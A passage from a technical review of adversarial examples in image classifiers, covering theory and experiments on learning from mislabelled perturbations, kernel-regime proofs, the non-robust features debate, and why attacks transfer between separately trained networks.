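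With random targets, the second network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, the target depends on the true class by a fixed rule, so every frog image gets the label "horse". The object a person sees in the image then predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would get every test image wrong. The second network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

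Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated both versions with other networks. With $\ell_2$ perturbations, they got these accuracies on clean test images:

| Dataset | Random targets | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% |

The usual interpretation depends on the second network being tested on clean images. If every training image labelled "horse" had a small watermark, a network would easily learn the watermark, but this would not help it classify ordinary photographs of horses, which have no watermark. To classify clean images correctly, the second network must therefore learn something from the perturbations that is also present in clean images and predicts their class. With random targets, a little of the accuracy could come from robust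 features that the perturbation shifts slightly. This can't explain the result with fixed-rule targets, because there the robust features would lead the network to predict the wrong class.

The effect has limits. When Kumano and colleagues perturbed only a few pixels, the second network reached 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets. On MNIST with the fixed rule, it reached only 0.71%, evidently because it had learned the visible digits. When they added perturbations to pure noise instead of images, accuracy was about 30% on MNIST and no better than guessing on CIFAR-10.

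### Two proofs with different assumptions

Kumano and colleagues gave the first proof that a network can learn from mislabelled adversarial examples, for networks free to change their features. Later in 2024, they proved it for lazy training too. Both proofs concern two-layer networks trained by gradient flow on two classes. They show that, on suitable inputs, a network trained on the mislabelled examples makes the same predictions as the network used to create them.

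| Assumption | Feature-learning proof | Lazy proof |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Nearly orthogonal | Any |
| Perturbation | Step towards the decision boundary, computed from theory | One ordinary gradient step |
| Size of perturbation | At most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ | Any |
| Training time | Infinite | Any |
| Loss | Exponential or logistic | Any differentiable loss that never rewards a wrong answer |
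| Biases | None | Allowed |
| Activation | Leaky ReLU | ReLU or leaky ReLU |
| Width | Any | At least of order $d^2$, and more for longer training |

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope $\gamma$ instead of setting them to zero.

The feature-learning proof relies on the bias of long training towards large margins. For nearly orthogonal inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, this bias gives the network a linear decision boundary. At $z$, the network predicts the sign of $\sum_i\lambda_i y_i\,x_i\cdot z$, where the weights $\lambda_i$ are all positive. Let $u$ be the unit vector along $\sum_i\lambda_i y_i x_i$. The best perturbation of length $\epsilon$ towards a target $t_i=\pm1$ is $\epsilon\,t_i u$, which is the same for every image apart from its sign.

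If the perturbed images are also nearly orthogonal, the second network has a linear boundary of the same form, with new positive weights $\lambda'_i$:

$$\sum_i\lambda'_i t_i\,(x_i+\epsilon\,t_i u)\cdot z=\sum_i\lambda'_i t_i\,x_i\cdot z+\epsilon\Big(\sum_i\lambda'_i\Big)\,u\cdot z .$$

The target appears once in the label and once in the perturbation, so it cancels in the last term, which has the sign of the first network's prediction. The other term comes from the images themselves, and its parts mostly cancel when the targets are random. For large $n$, it is too small to change the sign of the sum unless $z$ closely resembles a few of the training images.

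For inputs of equal length, the orthogonality condition requires the cosine between any two to be at most $\gamma^3/(3n)$. Inputs with such small cosines are linearly independent, so there can be at most $d$ of them. The theorem therefore cannot cover the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, which have only 3,072 coordinates each.

### How the lazy proof works

The lazy proof is easiest to follow for the simplest loss it allows, $-y f(x)$, under which every training input pulls on the weights equally strongly throughout training. The network is so wide that few neurons switch on or off, and after training time $T$ its gradient with respect to the input is approximately

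$$\nabla f(x)\approx\xi+\frac Tn\sum_{k=1}^n y_k\,\Phi(x,x_k)\,x_k .$$

For ReLU, $\Phi(x,x_k)$ is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. The vector $\xi$ is mostly the random slope from initialization. Its length is at most of order one, up to logarithmic factors, while the sum can grow like $T\sqrt d$. Once the sum is much larger than $\xi$, the perturbation is nearly parallel to a weighted sum of the training inputs.

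When a perturbation is a weighted sum of training inputs, the information is in the weights, because every input enters with the sign of its label. Being such a sum is not informative by itself. If there are more inputs than dimensions, the inputs usually span the whole space, so every vector is a weighted sum of them. Kumano and colleagues remark that a single perturbation can contain the entire training set without loss, but this applies to special cases such as orthogonal inputs.

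The second network, trained for time $T'$, obeys the same formula with the perturbations $r_i$ as its training inputs. The target again cancels. Up to positive factors, the main parts of the two networks' outputs are

$$\hat f(z)=\frac1n\sum_k y_k\,\Phi(x_k,z)\;x_k\cdot z,$$

$$\hat g(z)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_i\Phi(r_i,z)\sum_k y_k\,\Phi(x_i,x_k)\;x_k\cdot z .$$

If targets are random and the second network trains on the perturbations alone, the two networks agree at $z$ with high probability under three conditions, up to constants and logarithms:

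$$|\hat f(z)|>1+\frac1T,$$

$$|\hat g(z)|>\frac1T+\frac{\sqrt d}{\epsilon}\Big(\frac1{T'}+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big),$$

$$\mathrm{sign}\,\hat f(z)=\mathrm{sign}\,\hat g(z).$$

The first two are margin conditions, which ensure that the main parts outweigh everything the approximation leaves out, including both networks' random initial functions. The mislabelled images add noise, so training on perturbed images instead of perturbations alone raises the second threshold and requires more samples.

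The sign condition matters most. Both $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ are sums of the same products $y_k\,x_k\cdot z$, but with different positive weights. If these products mostly have the same sign, the weights hardly matter and the condition holds. If half are positive and half negative, the two sums can have different signs.

The theorem applies to any data distribution because its conditions concern each test input separately, but it does not establish how many inputs of a real dataset satisfy them. Kumano and colleagues tested this on Gaussian data and on two easy pairs of image classes, digit 1 versus digit 2 and T-shirts versus ankle boots. They found about 100 neurons were enough on the Gaussian data. With all constants set to one and $T=T'=1$, the theorem would require about 38 million neurons at $d=3072$.

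### A worked example

Suppose each training input is $x_i=y_i\mu$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 per coordinate, with $\|\mu\|=1$, $d=3072$ and $n=10{,}000$. One input gives almost no information about $\mu$, because the noise is about 55 times as long as the signal, which makes the cosine between $y_i x_i$ and $\mu$ about 0.018.

Now give all inputs equal weight, which is a good approximation because they are nearly orthogonal to each other and $\Phi$ is therefore almost constant. Their average is

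$$\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i=\mu+\text{noise of length }\sqrt{d/n}\approx0.55 .$$

The average has length 1.14, and its cosine with $\mu$ is $1/\sqrt{1+0.307}\approx0.87$. A perturbation along the average's direction $u$ looks like noise next to any single image, but it points mostly along the true difference between the classes. A linear classifier that uses $u$ is 81% accurate on new inputs, close to the best possible 84%.

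The second classifier is the same average, computed with each input replaced by $x_i+\epsilon\,t_i u$ and labelled $t_i$. With random targets, the original images contribute only random noise of length 0.55, and the perturbations contribute $\epsilon u$. If every target is the wrong class, the original images contribute $-1.14\,u$ and the total is $(\epsilon-1.14)\,u$.

| Perturbation size $\epsilon$ | Share of input length | Accuracy, random targets | Accuracy, all targets wrong |
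|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 72% | 19% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 78% | 19% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 80% | 81% |

The example suggests why the fixed-rule version of the experiment is harder. With random targets, a perturbation only has to outweigh noise, but with a fixed rule it has to outweigh the real signal in the images, which now favours the wrong class.

If its constants are one, the lazy theorem does not cover this example, because the main part $\hat f(z)$ is typically about 0.5, too small for the first margin condition. In the limit of infinite width, however, the first network's output is its initial output plus $T\hat f(z)$, so training for long enough makes the initial output negligible.

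The second classifier also inherits the first one's mistakes, because $u$ contains the noise of the original training set. Both proofs show only that the second network copies the first, whatever the first has learned. In one simulation, Kumano and colleagues gave random inputs random labels, so there were no class features to learn and the first network could only memorise. A second network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise vectors in 10,000 dimensions then reproduced 99% of those labels. With 100 vectors, roughly the most that the theorem for noise allows at this dimension, it reproduced 65%. Evidence that perturbations contain features of real classes must therefore come from accuracy on new images, as in the original experiment.

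### Perturbations from untrained networks

Perturbations can be easy to learn from without containing any information about the data. In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) labelled one-step gradient perturbations with the true labels of the images they attack. They proved that, for a random two-layer network, a linear classifier can separate these perturbations by label with high probability.

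The separating direction is $\sum_s a_s w_s$, which also gives a random network its universal perturbation. The gradient at any input has a cosine of about 0.71 with this direction. An attack on an input with label $y$ follows the gradient multiplied by $-y$, so attacks on the two classes fall on opposite sides. The direction depends only on the random weights and would classify clean images no better than guessing. The linear classifier recovers the label that the attacker used to compute the perturbation.

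Zhang and colleagues proved the same for lazily trained networks, again with a direction built from the initial weights. The gradient of a lazy network therefore has two parts that another network can learn from. The initial slope $\xi$ predicts the target perfectly in the perturbed training set but is useless on clean images. The weighted sum of training inputs is useful on both the perturbed set and clean images. In the worked example, the sum has length about $0.38\,T$ and the initial slope has length about 0.71, so the useful part is larger only after $T\approx2$.

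Separability also seems to depend on the training regime. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.001, a linear model fitted the perturbations perfectly throughout training and did well on perturbations of test images. With a learning rate of 0.1, separability weakened, though the perturbations were still easier to classify than the images. Besides the larger movement of the weights, Zhang and colleagues identify a second cause, which is that the error signal at the last layer carries less clear information about the label as the training loss falls. Computing the attack with a softer softmax, which evens out the predicted probabilities, partly restored separability without any change to the network. Fort and colleagues found that a low learning rate does not put a network of ordinary width in the kernel regime. So separability is not a reliable test of whether features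 moved.

### Are these real features?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that non-robust features are useful only for supervised classification. They used another dataset from the 2019 work, made by altering randomly chosen images until a standard network's hidden representation of each one matched that of a target image. They trained networks on these images without labels, using three self-supervised methods: recognising altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then used a linear classifier on the resulting representations to measure how much the networks had learned about the classes.

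For each method, Li and colleagues divided this accuracy by the accuracy the method reaches when trained on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across supervised training and the three other methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, comparable to a backdoor pattern, which is a meaningless mark that an attacker plants in the training data.

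The comparison with a backdoor is overstated, because non-robust features help classify clean test images and a planted mark does not. The low ratio is also compatible with these features being useful as Ilyas and colleagues define it, which is being correlated with the label. In the two-pixel problem, the fragile second pixel predicts the label perfectly but accounts for only 1% of the average squared size of the input, so representing it would do little to reduce the error of a method that learns to reconstruct images. The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that perturbations contain the defining features of a horse, in a sense that any good representation would capture.

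Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples by Nakkiran from which no network learns to generalise.

### What could tell the regimes apart

The mislabelled-data experiment should succeed whether or not features change. In both proofs, the perturbation is close to a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by the sign of its label, and the second network recovers that sum. Even in the feature-learning proof, the trained network classifies like a linear function of the input, which needs no features beyond the original input coordinates.

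The accuracies do not show which explanation is correct either. The 77.1% on CIFAR-10 lies between the accuracies Chizat and colleagues report for their linearized networks and for other fixed representations, all trained with correct labels. The proof for lazy training also covers only features close to the raw pixels, as Kumano and colleagues acknowledge, whereas deep networks may use more abstract ones.

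A more informative experiment would compare perturbations computed from an accurate kernel fixed before training with perturbations computed from an ordinary network stopped at the same clean accuracy. Both sets would use the same images, targets and perturbation budget, and one would train identical new networks on each. If the new networks learned equally well from both sets, learned features would not be needed to explain the effect at that level of accuracy. If they learned much less from the kernel's set, the ordinary network's perturbations would contain class information that this kernel does not supply.

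One could also subtract from each of the ordinary network's perturbations the part that lies along the kernel's perturbation for the same image, then train a new network on the remainder. High accuracy on clean images would show that the remainder carries class information of its own. This test needs a control, because ordinary networks trained from different random starts also have somewhat different perturbations. The control would repeat the procedure with a second ordinary network in place of the kernel. The original remainder would point to learned features only if training on it gave clearly higher accuracy than training on the control's remainder.

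## Why adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks

Two networks trained from different random starts end up with different weights, yet a perturbation computed from one often fools the other. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, measured how often this happens for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. He perturbed images until one network assigned them to a chosen wrong class, then tested them on a newly trained network. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, 52.1% of the attacks made the new network predict the same wrong class. With $\ell_2$ perturbations of length up to 2.5, 82.5% did.

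Adversarial examples may transfer because separately trained networks share a kernel from the start, or because training on similar data gives them similar representations. The random gradient left over from initialization cannot explain transfer, because it points in nearly perpendicular directions in different networks.

### What networks share in the kernel regime

A lazily trained network's prediction is the kernel regression fit to the labels plus a remainder that comes from its random initial function. Wide networks with the same architecture and training data share the kernel-regression part. The remainder averages to zero over random initializations, so the shared part is the average prediction of these networks.

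The input gradients of two such networks therefore have the form $g_1=s+r_1$ and $g_2=s+r_2$, with a shared part $s$ and random parts $r_1$ and $r_2$. Suppose that the three vectors are perpendicular to each other and equally long. Then

$$\cos(g_1,g_2)=\frac{s\cdot s}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}=\frac{\|s\|^2}{2\|s\|^2}=0.5 .$$

If the random parts are $q$ times as long as the shared part, the cosine is $1/(1+q^2)$.

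A cosine of 0.5 means that a step along $g_1$ changes the second network's output half as much as the first's. If both networks have the same output at $x$ and are nearly linear around it, a step that barely fools the first network must be twice as long to fool the second, so transfer depends on the perturbation budget as well as the angle. An attack computed from the kernel follows $s$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each network's gradient, so it should transfer better than an attack computed from a single network. Averaging the gradients of ten networks cancels most of the random parts, and the average has a cosine of 0.67 with the gradient of an eleventh network.

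The shared part grows during training. In the earlier example with noisy inputs around $\pm\mu$, the two parts are about equally long at training time $T=2$, and by $T=10$ the cosine between two networks' gradients is about 0.97. If each network trains on its own sample of 10,000 inputs, the cosine levels off at about 0.77 because the noise in the two samples differs. The kernel explanation can therefore also account for transfer between networks trained on different data from the same source.

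It is much less clear how the fixed-kernel explanation would account for transfer between architectures, which have different kernels and so different shared parts. Two architectures may agree in their predictions but not in their slopes, though on some data the slopes must agree too. For the 100 orthogonal clusters, a perturbation of length 20 along $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$ fools both the averaging network and regression with the tangent kernel. For images, the evidence is only suggestive. The leading eigenfeatures that Tsilivis and Kempe computed look alike across seven kernels, but these tend to be the robust ones, whereas attacks mainly exploit the fragile ones.

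*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations from normally trained networks transfer well between closely related architectures, such as a small and a larger vision transformer, but tend to transfer poorly between unrelated ones. The paper attributes this to similar learned features. However, closely related architectures probably also have similar initial kernels, so a fixed-kernel explanation also fits the pattern.

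No theorem appears to predict how large the shared part is for real images. Analyses of normally trained networks in the kernel regime "remain scarce", according to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026). The explanation also assumes a fixed kernel, but in Loo and colleagues' experiments, attacks generated from the initial kernel of a practical ResNet-18 did not transfer to the trained network.

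### More features than dimensions

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) attributes transfer to how networks store what they learn. A hidden layer often represents more features than it has dimensions, which is known as superposition, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. ResNet-18, for example, distinguishes the 1,000 ImageNet classes using a 512-dimensional representation.

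Let the hidden representation be $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the input and $v_i$ is its direction, of length one. Reading out feature $j$ gives

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays manageable on natural inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that do not occur in natural inputs. The dense mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's model are harmful for a similar reason.

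A network with three classes and two hidden dimensions shows the effect. Each input coordinate is the evidence for one class, and the correct class has the most evidence. The class directions are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and the network uses them both to store the evidence and to read it out. Its outputs are

$$z_1=x_1+0.71\,x_3,\qquad z_2=x_2-0.71\,x_3,\qquad z_3=x_3+0.71\,(x_1-x_2).$$

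For $x=(0.5,\,0.6,\,0)$, the outputs are 0.50, 0.60 and −0.07, and the network correctly chooses class 2. Raising $x_3$ to 0.1 changes the outputs to 0.57, 0.53 and 0.03, so the network now chooses class 1. Class 2 still has the most evidence, and the attacker changed only the evidence for class 3.

Another network might store class 3 in the opposite direction, $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. The same perturbation then gives outputs of 0.43, 0.67 and 0.17, which makes the correct answer more secure. That network is just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations.

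For any linear network with encoder $W_e$ and readout directions $w_c$, the $\ell_2$ perturbation that most raises class $j$ relative to class $i$ is

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_j-w_i).$$

Rotating all the hidden directions together does not change $\delta$. Two networks therefore have the same best attacks if the angles between features are the same in both, even if their weights differ.

### The synthetic experiments

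Stevinson and colleagues trained linear networks on a larger version of this task, with $k$ classes and a hidden layer of width $m<k$. Most input coordinates were zero, and the networks reached over 95% accuracy. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's prediction without changing the correct class, which can be recomputed exactly after each perturbation.

PGD perturbations had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted direction. This agreement is almost automatic, because $W_e^\top(w_j-w_i)$ is the gradient of the difference between the two outputs. The transfer experiments are more informative. Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tended to be active together and compared 45 pairs of networks with different random initializations. The similarities below are for six classes in two dimensions.

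| Correlations in the data | Similarity of class angles | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes active in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes on a circle active together | 0.92 | 98% |

Strong correlations leave essentially one good arrangement of the classes, so all the networks learn it. Without correlations, many arrangements work equally well, and each random start leads to a different one.

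Several controls link the vulnerability to superposition. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget tested. When one class direction had to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

At a fixed width, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. More classes also make the task harder, but this does not explain the whole drop, because robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

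These results show that superposition is enough to make a network fragile, and that a shared arrangement of features is enough for attacks to transfer. The fragility does not require learning, since a fixed random encoder would also compress many classes into few dimensions and cause interference. However, the arrangement of features in a random encoder would differ from one network to the next. In these experiments, learning from correlated data makes the arrangements similar.

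### Does interference cause transfer between image classifiers?

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow linear layer before the output. They compared each successful attack's effect on the class outputs, excluding the original and target classes, with the effect predicted from the angles between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions in the narrow layer to 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. ResNet-50 networks showed the same trend.

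The effect also occurred without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions a transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they measure how closely attacks follow the predicted direction, not whether interference makes those attacks possible with a small budget. Each class output is $w_c\cdot h$, so a perturbation that moves $h$ by $\Delta h$ changes that output by $w_c\cdot\Delta h$. The prediction replaces $\Delta h$ with the difference between the target's and the original class's directions. In two dimensions, a successful attack has few other ways to move $h$.

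Robust accuracy suggests that interference in the last layer is not the main cause. On CIFAR-10, the mean absolute cosine between class directions fell from 0.61 with two dimensions to 0.12 with ten, yet robust accuracy at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the uniformly low robust accuracy as evidence that reduced capacity is not the cause, but it is equally evidence against interference between the class directions. Interference in earlier layers could still be responsible, but the study did not measure it there, apart from a preliminary look at how attacks change hidden features.

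They also did not measure transfer between image classifiers. They found that networks with different random starts arranged the classes similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between their sets of angles. This similarity disappeared when the networks started from a transformer pretrained on millions of images, and the order of the classes then differed between runs. The explanation therefore predicts poor transfer between these fine-tuned networks, to the extent that last-layer angles matter. If attacks still transferred well, there would have to be another cause, perhaps the earlier layers that the networks inherit from the same pretrained model.

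Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. For ordinary image networks, they have shown that attacks are related to the class angles, but not that these angles cause fragility or transfer.

### Targets with hand-designed features

If transfer requires both networks to learn similar features, adversarial examples should not fool a classifier that learns no features. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) tested this with histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a set of hand-designed features from 2005. HOG divides a greyscale image into cells and records the strength of edges in a few directions within each cell.

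Hsain and colleagues generated the attacks with VGG16, a deep convolutional network they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The table shows their results for the basic HOG settings and changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. The cross-validated accuracy is for clean images the classifier had not trained on, while the other columns are for its training images.

| Classifier using HOG features | Cross-validated | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
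|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |
| Small neural network | – | 48.5% | 28.0% | 34.9% |

Across all HOG settings, FGSM at this budget reduced accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its clean value. It reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, which learns its own features, from 90% to 77%.

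Testing on training images exaggerates some of these drops. The kernel machine scored 74.3% on images it had memorised but only 33.4% on other images, so its fall to 31.0% under attack may mostly reflect losing the benefit of memorisation. The same applies to nearest neighbours. The linear machine gives the clearest evidence of transfer, because it had memorised almost nothing and still lost 14.6 percentage points.

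Even that drop may not be specific to adversarial perturbations, because Hsain and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size. FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 40 combinations of classifier and settings. Hsain and colleagues suggest that this is because PGD exploits details peculiar to VGG16. A simpler possibility is that FGSM disturbs the edges more, because it changes nearly every pixel by the full 4/255 while PGD changes some pixels by less.

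If the result holds up against random noise, it shows that the target doesn't have to learn features for attacks to transfer. It doesn't show the same for the source, because VGG16 had learned its features. Edges help identify objects whether a network learns them or a person builds them in, so the data could give both classifiers a common weakness. Showing that transfer needs no feature learning at all would require a source with fixed features too. Tsilivis and Kempe provide such a case, but only for lazy networks with the same architecture as the kernel.

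### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran also showed that an attacker can avoid transfer. He trained ten additional ResNet-18 networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ and searched for perturbations that fool the target network $f$ but not these ten, by minimising

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The attacks still succeeded against $f$ about 99% of the time, but their success rate on a new network not used in the search fell from 52.1% to 0.8% for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and from 82.5% to 1.7% for $\ell_2$ attacks.

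Networks learned nothing useful about the true classes from adversarial examples that do not transfer. Nakkiran repeated the experiment of training networks on mislabelled adversarial examples, with target labels set by a fixed rule. Networks trained on ordinary $\ell_\infty$ perturbations reached 23.7% accuracy on clean test images, while those trained on non-transferring perturbations reached 2.5%. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

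The kernel explanation also predicts adversarial examples that do not transfer. In the case with equal parts, an attacker can follow $r_1$ instead of $g_1$. The step must be 1.4 times as long to fool the first network, and to first order it has no effect on the second. Finding such examples therefore does not favour either explanation.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposes scoring adversarial examples by their effect on four other networks that differ from the target only in their random initialization. The score compares the networks' average output on the original and perturbed images. It is near 1 if the output changes as much as it does between clean images of the two classes, and near 0 if it hardly changes. The paper calls examples with a low score "adversarial bugs".

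For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at a perturbation budget of 1/255, compared with 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The paper concludes that small perturbations often exploit weaknesses specific to one network, while larger ones mostly change features that all the networks use.

A low score at a small budget could also mean that the step was too short. With a cosine of 0.5, a step that just barely fools one network takes another only halfway to its decision boundary, and the second network's output may change little. A larger step in the same direction would fool both. The score alone therefore can't distinguish a weakness specific to one network from a short step in a shared direction. The paper says that the two kinds probably form a continuum.

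Other tests in the paper suggest a real difference between ordinary adversarial examples and those made by Nakkiran's method. After random crops, rotations and colour changes, the ordinary examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while those made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

The two kinds also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network so that small changes to its weights raise the loss only a little. At 1/255, it lowered the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at 0.013 per pixel, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. An explanation of why attacks transfer may therefore not cover every attack that works on a single network.

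### Comparing the explanations on the same networks

No published experiment appears to compare the two explanations directly. One could do so by measuring transfer between many pairs of trained networks and checking how well three quantities predict it:

- the agreement between attacks computed from the two networks' initial kernels, or from the infinite-width kernels of their architectures;
- the agreement between attacks computed from their learned kernels;
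- the similarity of the interference measured in their hidden layers.

The pairs should include networks that differ only in their random initialization, networks trained on separate samples, and networks with different architectures. The initial kernels should be reasonably accurate classifiers, and the comparison should match clean accuracy and subtract the effect of random noise of the same size.

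If the initial kernels predicted transfer as well as the other two quantities did, learned features would not be needed to explain it. If they predicted it only within an architecture, the kernel explanation would be incomplete, as existing evidence already suggests. Learned kernels and interference both come from the trained network and may rise and fall together, so separating them would take an intervention. One could change the width of a hidden layer or the correlations in the data, as Stevinson and colleagues did in their synthetic task, and measure whether transfer between image classifiers changes with interference.
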